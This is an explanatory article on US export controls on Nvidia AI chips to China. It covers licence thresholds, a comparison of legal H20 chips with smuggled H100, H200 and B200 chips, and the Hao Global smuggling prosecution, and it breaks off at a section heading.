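# Smuggled AI Chips in China: Export Controls, Enforcement and Tariffs

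## What US export controls cover and how AI chips are sold

Smuggled AI chips are advanced processors, mostly from the American company Nvidia, that reach Chinese buyers in breach of US export law. The trade developed after October 2022, when the United States began to require a licence for sales of its most powerful AI chips to China and announced that it would refuse most applications. Chinese firms kept buying the chips, some of which came through front companies in third countries and were resold on a black market inside China. Since 2025 Washington has also allowed sales of weaker or older chips in return for payment, first a 15% share of the revenue from Nvidia's H20 chip and then a 25% tariff on the stronger H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, decides which chips need a licence and who gets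 one.

### The chips and the servers that hold them

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel. Engineers first built GPUs to draw images for games and design software. GPUs also suit AI because most of the work is multiplying grids of numbers, and a GPU can calculate many entries of the result at once, as Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). In 2017 Nvidia added special circuits for this, called Tensor Cores. Each first-generation Tensor Core could multiply two four-by-four grids and add a third in one tick of the chip's clock, a total of 64 multiply-and-add steps. The export rules measure a chip by how many of these steps it can do in a second.

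Data-centre GPUs usually have faster and more expensive memory than gaming cards, and they have fast links for exchanging results with nearby GPUs. They are housed in machines called servers, which usually hold eight each. Smugglers mostly move chips inside servers, and black-market dealers tend to quote prices per server.

Large AI models need many of these chips. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers using huge quantities of text or images. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that Ansari discusses in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A chip running continuously at 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to do that many. Ten thousand such chips would need under twelve days in theory, but longer in practice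 because they have to wait for one another. Answering a question with a finished model takes far less computation than training it, but a service with millions of users answers questions all day.

AI developers need more chips even as chips improve, because their demand for computing grows faster than chip speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of Nvidia's best data-centre GPUs on 16-bit numbers doubled about every 17 months, and estimated that AI's demand for computing doubles every six to ten months. Developers have covered much of the difference by buying more chips. A company training a leading model therefore needs thousands of them, while a few dozen smuggled chips can equip a university laboratory.

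### The controls of October 2022 and October 2023

BIS issued the first controls on 7 October 2022, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Its reasons were mainly military. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, and to monitor its own citizens. The rule required a licence for exports to China, re-exports to China from another foreign country, and transfers from one holder to another inside China. It also covered certain chips made abroad with American technology or software. Without that provision, the controls would have missed most of the chips they targeted, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Nvidia's leading processors.

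A chip fell under the 2022 rule only if it met two tests together. It had to reach a processing score of 4,800, and it had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. In 2023 BIS restated the score as *total processing performance* (TPP), with this formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is often the speed printed on the datasheet. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip multiplies. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, the same as one that does 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. BIS uses the highest score if a chip handles several bit lengths, and adds the scores together if the chip has several processing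 units. It ignores the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros in the data.

Because the rule covered only chips that met both tests, a chip could keep its full processing speed and escape the rule with a slower connection to other chips. Nvidia designed its China models, the A800 and H800, around that limit, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The company had good reason to keep selling to China. The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* put the country's share of Nvidia's revenue at about 22% before the first controls and 13% by 2025.

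BIS closed this route in October 2023 with a second rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November. It dropped the connection-speed test and added a measure called performance density, which is TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's modern logic circuitry. Without this measure, a buyer could combine many small chips into the equivalent of a few forbidden ones. For example, a chip with a TPP of 4,800 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 6. If the design were cut into three, each piece would have a TPP of only 1,600, well under the old limit, but its density would still be 6 and the new rule would still cover it.

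For data-centre chips bound for China, the 2023 thresholds worked as follows.

| TPP | Performance density | What the seller needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | A licence, with a presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Advance notice to BIS |
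| Anything lower | Anything lower | No licence under these thresholds |

BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object after receiving advance notice, and sellers could not use this process for military buyers. The thresholds did not apply to gaming chips that scored below 4,800.

Nvidia then designed new chips. A chip that does 290 trillion 8-bit operations a second on 800 square millimetres of silicon, for example, has a TPP of 2,320 and a density of 2.9, which are below every threshold in the table. The H20 is a chip of this kind. Neither measure counts memory, so a chip with modest processing speed could still have a lot of it. Washington did not oppose such sales at the time. In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher quotes Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, as saying that American firms "can, will and should sell AI chips" to China while keeping the best ones for the United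 States and its allies.

The effect of a licence requirement depends on how BIS reviews applications. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses an application unless the applicant gives a strong reason to approve it. Under case-by-case review, it weighs each application on its merits; the 2022 rule listed the level of the technology, the customers and the seller's compliance plans as factors. Exports to China of chips above the upper thresholds faced a presumption of denial from the start. In January 2026, BIS moved the H200 and its equivalents to case-by-case review (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this change narrowed the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

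BIS had read reports of Chinese companies buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running them in data centres abroad. Its 2023 rule therefore also extended the licence requirement to a longer list of countries, most of which could expect approval, and to any company headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there, wherever it operated. Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand were not on the country list, so a locally owned buyer there could import the best Nvidia servers without a US licence. In practice, this was still the case until November 2026.

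### From Nvidia to the end user

In an ordinary sale, Nvidia designs the chip, TSMC makes it, and Nvidia sells it to a server maker such as Super Micro or Dell. The server maker builds eight chips into a server, which it sells either to a large cloud company or to a distributor that supplies smaller data centres. The cloud company installs the server and rents computing time to end users, who may be AI developers, banks or research groups. Some end users buy their own servers instead.

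No official tracks the machine along this route. US law requires whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chip to establish what the item is, who is buying it and where it will go, and to apply for a licence if one is required. BIS checks the buyer before a sale only if the seller applies for a licence or files a notice. For other sales, it publishes "red flags", warning signs that should lead a seller to ask more questions. It added five in 2023.

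The checks tend to weaken with distance from Nvidia. Nvidia vets the server makers, mostly large firms it has dealt with for years. The server maker vets its distributor and may ask for the final customer's name, but often has only documents to rely on. The distributor is supposed to vet the data-centre operator, but loses a sale if it finds a problem. Finally, the cloud company decides whom to rent to. A 2023 executive order called for American cloud providers to verify foreign customers' identities, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Even a careful provider sees only its own accounts, and Ansari points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its work among several others.

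The controls depend on someone being able to confirm who is using a chip after it is sold and notice if it moves to another country, but Ansari judges that they provide no way to do either. Smugglers exploit this gap. A person familiar with the trade told The Economist that goods often pass through several jurisdictions and front companies, with doctored export papers and false labels to get them past customs. The server maker at the start of such a chain may be a victim of the fraud or a party to it. The paperwork can look the same in both cases, so prosecutors have to show what people knew.

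### What is illegal, and where

Under US law, it is illegal to send a controlled chip to China without the required licence, or to get one out of the United States by naming a false destination. Diversion means sending a chip to a different buyer or country from the one declared at export. The law also applies abroad. A Malaysian company that ships a controlled server on to Shenzhen has made an unlicensed re-export, even if no American took part. General Prohibition 10 also forbids people to deal in goods that they know were exported unlawfully. This covers a reseller in China, though American prosecutors can do little about a person who stays there.

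The export controls are American rules, and trading in the chips inside China has not generally been a crime there. In July 2025 the Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* described receiving and selling restricted Nvidia chips in China as legal. Its reporters used company filings and dozens of sales contracts to identify several Chinese distributors supplying the B200, a chip banned for sale to China, to companies that equip data centres. Public institutions have bought restricted chips too. The American research group C4ADS (2026) examined Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes acquired at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. These records suggest that the buyers did not fear the Chinese police. But the purchases were not fully open, because the chips were included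 in much larger contracts and the sellers lacked the usual credentials.

Renting computing time on AI chips is separate from smuggling them, because the renter receives no chips and no hardware enters China. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies use data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand to train AI models. Before November 2026, US rules did not clearly require a licence for such rentals if the data centre belonged to a local or American firm that had bought its chips lawfully.

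Chinese groups can also buy chips through foreign subsidiaries, in which case they own the hardware. The 2023 rule required a licence for such purchases, but exporters later had some reason to doubt that it still applied. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a plan for worldwide licensing, moved part of the requirement to another place in the regulations. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026, the agency declared that the original requirement had been in force all along, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). One anonymous industry source, cited by the South China Morning Post, put the number of chips shipped by then in the hundreds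 of thousands. If that estimate is even roughly right, Chinese companies obtained a great deal of computing power through sales that the sellers may have thought lawful.

The November 2026 rule brought large-scale remote access under the licence system. In the same document, BIS made claims about the legality of earlier rental deals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls these claims "significant but contestable".

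### Main policy turns, 2022 to December 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS issues the first controls on AI chips for China.
- 18 January 2023: BIS publishes the extension of the controls to Macau, in *Updates to the Controls To Add Macau* (2023).
- 17 October 2023: BIS drops the connection-speed test and adds performance density.
- December 2024: The Bureau of Industry and Security adds controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use.
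- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, with most compliance dates set for 15 May, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg noted in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halts H20 sales by requiring a licence.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The administration tells Nvidia that H20 sales can resume.
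- August 2025: The government announces a 15% charge on those sales.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announces that he will allow H200 sales to China for a 25% fee, a step that Pillsbury, a law firm, traces into the rule of the following month.
- January 2026: BIS adopts case-by-case review for the H200, and a 25% import tariff serves to collect the fee, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains.
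- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence.
- 19 November 2026: New licence rules take effect for remote access and for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil; BIS formally rescinds most of the AI Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: The November rule is in force while BIS takes public comments on it, until 19 January 2027.

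## The H20 compared with smuggled H100, H200 and B200 chips

For most of 2024, a Chinese company that wanted Nvidia hardware could buy the H20 lawfully or pay a dealer for a smuggled H100. The better choice depended on the work, because the H20 is far slower than the H100 at training a model but about as fast at generating text with a finished one. The H20 also costs more per unit of processing speed but less per unit of memory speed.

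### Specifications

The H20, H100 and H200 belong to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which began in 2022. The A100 dates from 2020, and the B200 and B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. The table lists speed in trillions of operations per second, excluding the extra speed some chips gain by skipping zeros. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, and chip-to-chip bandwidth is how fast it can exchange data with other chips in the same server.

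| Chip | 8-bit operations | 16-bit operations | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 624 | 312 | 80 | 2.0 | 600 | 4,992 |
| H20 | 296 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 | 2,368 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 990 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 | 15,840 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 990 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 | 15,840 |
| B200 | 4,500 | 2,250 | 180 | 7.7 | 1,800 | 36,000 |
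| B300 | about 4,500 | about 2,250 | 288 | 8.0 | 1,800 | about 56,000 |

An official H20 datasheet is hard to find. In the forum thread *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, user 12150073 asked Nvidia for one after seeing figures only on unofficial websites, and someone suggested contacting the sales team. The H20 figures here come from *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which engineers at Ant Group, a Chinese payments company with very large H20 clusters, compared the chip with the H800. The A100's speed and memory figures come from *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), and the H200's come from a Lenovo Press product guide. Lenovo Press lists the B200's chip-to-chip bandwidth as 900 GB/s, which appears to count only one direction, while the table counts both.

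Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300's TPP is 23.6 times the H20's. The B300's TPP is well above the B200's because Nvidia made the B300 faster at 4-bit calculations, which determine its score.

Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just within the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia made the chip by cutting down the H100's silicon, according to Tom's Hardware. That silicon measures 814 square millimetres, which gives the H20 a performance density of about 2.9, also under the limit. Because the rule no longer limited connection speed, Nvidia could give the H20 the full 900 GB/s, more than twice what the H800 had. The policy researcher Lennart Heim says in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that Nvidia "maxed out the specifications that are not controlled", above all memory bandwidth.

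### Why training and text generation need different chips

Suppose a model has 70 billion weights (the numbers set during training), each taking up one byte. To write one token, which is a word or part of a word, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory and do about 140 billion operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. An H20 reads 4,000 gigabytes a second, so it can write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user, compared with at most 48 for an H100. Processing speed hardly matters here, because writing 57 tokens a second uses less than 3% of the H20's capacity for calculation.

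In training, a chip processes thousands of tokens together, so it can read a weight from memory once and use it thousands of times. The processor, rather than memory, therefore limits training speed. At their theoretical 8-bit speeds, 10,000 H20s would need 39 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The same number of H100s would need just under six days, and B200s under three.

Liu (2026), in *Think Before You Grid-Search*, divides each chip's processing speed by its memory bandwidth to find when a task is limited by processing and when by memory. The H20 can do 74 operations for each byte it reads, and the H100 about 590. The H20 is 19% faster on tasks that need fewer than 74 operations per byte, where memory bandwidth limits both chips. The H100 is 6.7 times as fast on tasks that need more than 590, where processing speed limits both. The chips are equally fast at about 88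 operations per byte, where the H20 is limited by its processing speed and the H100 by its memory bandwidth.

Text generation usually falls well below that point. Liu calculated about 11 operations per byte for a DeepSeek model serving 64 users at once. Serving more users raises the number because the chip can use each weight it reads for several users, but it must also read a separate record of each user's conversation, which limits the increase.

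Before a model can answer, however, it has to process the prompt, handling many tokens at once, much as in training. Liu puts this work at roughly 1,000 operations per byte. For a prompt of 8,192 tokens, the DeepSeek model needs about 606 trillion operations. At half their peak speed, sixteen H20s would take 256 milliseconds and sixteen H100s about 38. A service built on H20s will tend to start its answers later and then write them quickly, so it is poorly suited to long documents with short answers.

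### How the H20 performs in use

The H20's reputation for outperforming the H100 dates from before the H20 went on sale. In November 2023, *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) put the H20 more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. ChinaTalk's *Ban the H20* and Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* later gave similar figures. The H20 has 19% more memory bandwidth than the H100, so the 2023 figure was probably projected from the specifications. It describes the best case for the H20, in which memory is the only limit.

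Ant Group's tests found that this best case no longer held when each chip handled many requests at once. Its engineers used a method that predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together, which uses spare processing power to reduce memory reads. With one request at a time, predicting more tokens ahead raised the speed from 43 to 52 tokens a second. With 32 requests per chip, it reduced total output from 675 to 554 tokens a second because the H20 had no processing power to spare. The company still found the chip good enough to run its services, and after tuning, each eight-chip server generated about 5,700 tokens a second.

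LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) reports tests of a 1.6-trillion-weight model on a later version of the H20 with 141 GB of memory. An eight-chip server generated 271 tokens a second for a single request, compared with a reported 383.7 on Blackwell B300s. The B300s were only 1.42 times as fast, although they have about 46 times the processing speed at the numerical precisions the two systems used.

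That comparison favors the H20 because it covers a single request, the case in which processing speed matters least, and because the engineers had tuned their software specifically for the H20. With a context of a million tokens, the server had memory for only one request at a time. Reading a prompt of that length took 43.7 seconds, even with the model spread over four servers. Still, the H20 could run one of the largest open models in August 2026, and LMSYS describes the chip as widely deployed.

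Text generation has also become part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to favour the better ones. Much of the computing goes into writing the answers. The Institute for Progress cited this in arguing that Washington should block exports of the H20. The argument has some merit, but the developer still needs fast processors to adjust the weights and to run the long first stage of training.

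### The cost of legal and smuggled computing

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's H20 imports between the chip's launch in 2024 and the ban of April 2025 at almost $18 billion, or about 220,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) of computing capacity. One H100e is the capacity of a single H100, measured in dense 8-bit operations per second. The imports worked out to roughly $82,000 per H100e.

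Epoch AI based its estimate for smuggled chips on the Financial Times' finding that more than $1 billion worth reached China in the three months after the ban. It estimated that $1 billion bought about 24,000 chips, 55% of them B200s, with a total capacity of about 44,000 H100e. That works out to about $23,000 per H100e, little more than a quarter of the price of the same capacity in legal H20s.

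The same figures give a price per unit of memory bandwidth. One H20 counts as 0.15 H100e, so 220,000 H100e is about 1.47 million H20s, at about $12,200 each. Each H20 has 4 TB/s of bandwidth, so buyers paid about $3,100 per TB/s. The price for the smuggled chips depends on which models made up the other 45%. If they were all H100s, the 24,000 smuggled chips had a combined bandwidth of about 138,000 TB/s and cost $7,300 per TB/s. If they were all H200s, the price was $6,500 per TB/s.

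| | Legal H20s, 2024 to April 2025 | Smuggled chips, April to July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | about $18 billion | about $1 billion |
| Number of chips | about 1.47 million | about 24,000 |
| Cost per chip | about $12,200 | about $41,700 |
| Cost per H100e | about $82,000 | about $23,000 |
| Cost per TB/s of memory bandwidth | about $3,100 | $6,500 to $7,300 |

By the second measure, the H20 costs less than half as much as the smuggled chips. The H100e counts only processing speed, which Nvidia had to cut in the H20, so it is a poor guide to the chip's value for a company that mainly generates text.

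Both calculations compare prices that cover different things. Dealers mostly sold complete servers, so the smuggled price includes ordinary processors, networking parts and a case, while the $18 billion may cover little more than the H20s themselves. Excluding the extra parts would make the smuggled chips look even cheaper per H100e. It would also narrow the H20's lead in bandwidth per dollar, but that lead would disappear only if the GPUs made up less than half of the server's price, which is unlikely in a server with eight of them.

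The mix of models matters more, because B200s lower the average cost per H100e. Each has more than twice the processing speed of an H100. The saving would be smaller for a batch of H100s alone. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* lists the H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, and Epoch AI notes that resale prices could be one and a half to two times the normal level. Even at $60,000, a smuggled H100 would be cheaper than the H20 per H100e, though it would cost almost six times as much per terabyte per second of memory bandwidth.

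An independent comparison by Del Sozzo and colleagues supports this. They divided each chip's TPP by its price at release and found that the B300 provided 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Their figures imply a ratio of about two for the H200. The 3.6-fold gap between the legal and smuggled prices per H100e falls between these two ratios, so it is plausible for a mixed batch.

### Warranty, support and supply

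A smuggled chip's lower price per unit of processing might not save the buyer money if the machine breaks. Nvidia told the Financial Times in July 2025 that it provides service and support only for authorised products. The owner of a smuggled server therefore has no warranty claim on Nvidia for a failed GPU and cannot call its engineers when a cluster does not run properly. A dealer may promise repairs, but the buyer then depends on that dealer staying in business and having parts.

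There is little public evidence on how often smuggled systems fail or what repairs cost. At the prices above, $23,000 per H100e for smuggled chips and $82,000 for H20s, a buyer who needed processing speed could lose about 70% of the smuggled capacity and still pay no more per working H100e than with H20s. This comparison leaves out the cost of interrupted work, which can be high in training, where thousands of chips work together and one fault can stop them all. A buyer with a few servers and a competent technician can probably manage without a warranty, but the risk is greater for a company planning a very large cluster.

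Software is less of a problem. Anyone can download Nvidia's basic programming tools, and engineers around the world write for the H100 and H200. According to Khan, Burga and colleagues (2025), in *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters in December 2025 mainly used Hopper chips. A smuggler's customer can use the public code written for such systems but lacks private help with unusual faults. H20 owners have had to do much of their own tuning, and Ant Group's improvements took considerable software work for one awkward chip.

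Nvidia's checks on large systems protect honest buyers but can also expose smugglers. Epoch AI cites a broker called William, whose $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was so large that it triggered a mandatory visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment had been properly installed.

Black-market supply is also uneven. In 2024, vendors described orders of 200 or 300 chips to reporters, and one mentioned an order for 2,000, but many dealt in dozens. A buyer who wants several thousand identical servers delivered on a schedule will have trouble getting them this way.

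But legal supply has not been dependable either. Washington stopped H20 sales in April 2025, and after it lifted the ban, Beijing restricted imports. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes Chinese commentary that cites the H20 as proof that the United States can quickly withdraw access it has granted. A Chinese company can reasonably expect better service with a legal H20, but it cannot count on buying more next year.

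### Tencent's Hunyuan-Large and the case against hardware controls

The H20 is weak at training but can still be used for it. In November 2024, the Chinese technology company Tencent released Hunyuan-Large, an open model that matched or beat leading open models such as Meta's Llama 3.1 on several tests. Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) examined the published code in *Whack-a-Chip* and concluded that hardware-based controls were futile.

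Tencent's own statement in the model's documentation is the direct evidence that it used H20s. The code is consistent with that statement, since it uses a communication library that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100 generation, and a fast networking feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre GPUs. These features rule out gaming cards and older chips, but they don't show whether the chips were H20s, A100s or H100s.

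Tencent used several techniques to train a strong model on slow chips. Hunyuan-Large is a *mixture of experts*, a model that uses only some of its parts to process each token, so each token takes less computation. Tencent did much of the arithmetic with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers. It also divided the model's weights and other training data among many GPUs, using Microsoft's free DeepSpeed software. The H20's 96 GB of memory helped, because developers using chips with less memory often have to process their data in smaller pieces.

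Training Hunyuan-Large would take roughly 85 days on 5,000 H20s and 13 days on 5,000 H100s, if the chips reached 40% of their 16-bit peak. This estimate assumes seven trillion training tokens, a plausible amount for such a model. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights for each token, and training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the total is about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. A rich company can accept 85 days for one model, but it would find the same slowdown much harder to accept for every experiment, or for a model that needs ten times as much computation.

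Gupta and colleagues understate this handicap. They write that the H20 has three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing a hardware news article whose headline gives a deficit of 28%. According to the specifications, the H20 has 15% of the H100's performance on the calculations that dominate AI training. Tencent therefore had to use many more chips or wait much longer than it would have with H100s. If the figure were three-quarters, Tencent's success would suggest that the controls had barely slowed it down.

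They argue more broadly that Chinese firms still get restricted chips and that better software lets these firms manage with weaker ones. On the first point, they found that Tencent had used A100s for an image model and that a team linked to the company had used eight H100s for research on generated video games. This does not establish smuggling, because the A100s could have come from stocks bought before October 2022, and some Chinese companies rented banned chips abroad.

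The second part of the argument supports a weaker conclusion than intended. Most of the methods in Hunyuan-Large are public, and American companies with H100s can use them too. If better software halves the computation that a model needs, it does so for everyone, and the company with faster chips keeps its advantage. Chinese developers still act as if hardware matters. According to McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing its biggest constraint.

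Hunyuan-Large shows that the 2023 thresholds left a gap. Tencent used the H20 legally, and BIS could have covered the chip by counting memory bandwidth or lowering the limit. Gupta and colleagues reply that each new limit will lead to another chip just beneath it, as happened with the H800 and then the H20. They would prefer the government to identify dangerous uses of AI and test what developers can achieve on limited hardware. This might warn Washington of new Chinese abilities, but it would not slow their development. "Futility" is too strong a word for a policy that can make training several times slower or more expensive, even if it cannot stop a determined company from producing a good model.

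### Huawei's chips

Chinese buyers can also choose domestic chips. Huawei's best chip at the end of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has a TPP of 12,032 and a memory bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*. That is five times the H20's processing score and 80% of its bandwidth. On paper, the 910C is much better for training, and the H20 has a modest advantage in generating text.

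Huawei's chips look better on paper than they perform. McGuire cites an assessment by DeepSeek researchers that the 910C delivers about 60% of an H100's performance in practice, and describes Huawei's chips as less reliable. Even at 60%, the 910C would be about four times as fast as an H20 in training, so a Chinese developer who could get enough of them would have little reason to train on H20s. But supply falls well short of Chinese demand, with most estimates of Huawei's 2025 production between 200,000 and 400,000 chips. Huawei's September 2025 roadmap also listed lower processing scores for its two 2026 chips than for the 910C, and included no chip stronger than the H200 until the end of 2027.

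### Which buyers can use an H20 instead

The H20 best suits a company, such as Ant Group, that runs chatbots for large numbers of people. Such a company needs memory bandwidth and capacity, and the H20 offers both for less money than a smuggled chip. It also needs equipment that it can insure, show to auditors and expand openly. It gains little from smuggled H100s unless its users send very long prompts.

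The H20 is a poor replacement for a developer training a large model from scratch. It takes about seven H20s to match one H100 and about fifteen to match one B200, and every added server needs space, power and network connections. If the developer cannot get enough Huawei chips or rent Nvidia's abroad, a smuggled B200 is worth much more to it than the difference in price. Reinforcement learning falls in between, because developers can use H20s to generate answers and a smaller number of fast chips to update the weights.

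Scientists often run physical simulations with 64-bit numbers for accuracy, and Tom's Hardware found the H20 to be 34 to 67 times slower than the H100 at such work. Even a small laboratory might therefore prefer one smuggled H100 server to a room full of H20s. This demand matters to Washington more than its size suggests, because BIS listed weapons design among its reasons for the original controls.

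Legal H20 sales can therefore draw away only some of the smugglers' customers. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling was already substantial in 2024, when Chinese companies could buy H20s legally and without a special charge. The H200, which BIS opened to case-by-case review in January 2026, is a much closer substitute. It has the same processing speed as the H100 and more and faster memory, so a buyer who can get one legally has almost no technical reason to want a smuggled H100. Smuggled Blackwells would still have some appeal. Khan and colleagues estimated that, at normal prices, a training cluster of H200s would cost about 50% more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

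## The Hao Global case: chips exported under false paperwork

In October 2024 Alan Hao Hsu, a businessman in the Houston suburbs, began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina for customers in China. He and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty a year later. The Justice Department announced the pleas on 8 December 2025, along with charges against two other men, under the name Operation Gatekeeper. Nicholas Ganjei, the federal prosecutor in Houston, called Hsu's conviction the first in an AI diversion case, KEDT (2025) reported.

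### Who pleaded guilty and who denies the charges

According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Texas, in *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips between October 2024 and May 2025. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them.

| Defendant | Part in the scheme | Charge | Plea | Maximum penalty |
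|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Hao Hsu | Bought and exported chips | Smuggling and unlawful export activities | Guilty, 10 October 2025 | 10 years for smuggling, 5 for the export offence |
| Hao Global | Hsu's company | The same | Guilty, 10 October 2025 | Fine of twice the gross gain |
| Fanyue "Tom" Gong | Allegedly ran the relabelling | Conspiracy to smuggle | Not guilty | 10 years |
| Benlin Yuan | Allegedly arranged an inspection and helped prepare a false story for BIS | Conspiracy to violate the Export Control Reform Act | Not guilty | 20 years and a $1 million fine |

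Hsu's plea establishes the facts he admitted, but it isn't proof against Gong or Yuan. The accusations against them come from two sworn complaints by BIS agents, which had to show only probable cause, a much lower standard than a jury would apply.

The court set Hsu's sentencing for 18 February 2026. Later press coverage of the case does not mention a sentence. Hsu agreed to cooperate with the authorities, and judges often postpone sentencing until a cooperating defendant has testified.

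### The sale and the first shipment

Hsu founded Hao Global in 2014 and left it inactive until October 2024, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China*. It then operated from a vacant office suite. The Wire China, which reconstructed the scheme from court papers, identifies the supplier as Lenovo, the Chinese-American computer maker. Hao Global first ordered 60 H100 baseboards, the circuit boards that hold a server's eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. Hsu told Lenovo's compliance staff that the chips were for a user in the United States, but the buyer was a company in Shenzhen.

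BIS could not review this sale in advance, because one American company can sell chips to another without a licence. The only check was Lenovo's own, and it failed. Lenovo should have asked hard questions about an order this large from a company with no trading history. Lenovo told The Wire China that Hsu had falsified his identity, his paperwork and his compliance assurances, and nothing in the court papers suggests that Lenovo took part in the scheme. Since the case became public, the law firm Arnold & Porter has advised sellers to identify the end user even when the customer is American (*DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025).

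A seller's checks can stop a suspicious order. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes a separate case in which three men allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using a false buyer in Thailand. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and a second attempt, for 500 servers, also failed.

The next check was the export declaration, which exporters or their shipping agents file themselves, so a false description goes through unless an official has a reason to doubt it. The goods were listed as "Computer Servers" in Hsu's paperwork. A courier flew them to Singapore in late November 2024 and then on to Hong Kong. The second flight required a US licence, but by then the chips had left the US and no one stopped them.

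Hsu's second customer was Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. It sent him $1.5 million in January 2025, and two days later he paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit on 300 baseboards worth $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. On 24 February, BIS agents in Atlanta stopped the first 32 baseboards. CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China* reports that the shipping information was incorrect and misclassified.

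The purchases continued after this seizure. Hao Global arranged another pickup from the supplier's distribution centre on 14 March, 18 days later. Investigators may have let the trade continue to trace the network, or the supplier may not have known about the seizure, but the public record does not show which.

### How many chips reached China

The $160 million figure covers far more than the chips that arrived. According to CyberScoop, the plea agreement concerns more than 7,000 GPUs that Hao Global exported or tried to export, an average of about $23,000 each. The best-documented delivery is the first, of up to 480 H100s.

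Covering Katy News reports that Hao Global paid only $53 million towards its orders, and that prosecutors estimate about $50 million worth of chips reached China, or roughly 2,200 chips at the average price. The estimate is uncertain because the Justice Department also gives a figure of just over $50 million for both the wire transfers and its seizures, and a reporter could have confused them, but it is consistent with the $53 million in payments. BIS agents put Hao Global's purchases at $60 million or more, enough for about 2,600 chips, so it is unlikely that close to 7,000 got through.

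### Relabelling and the tip of May 2025

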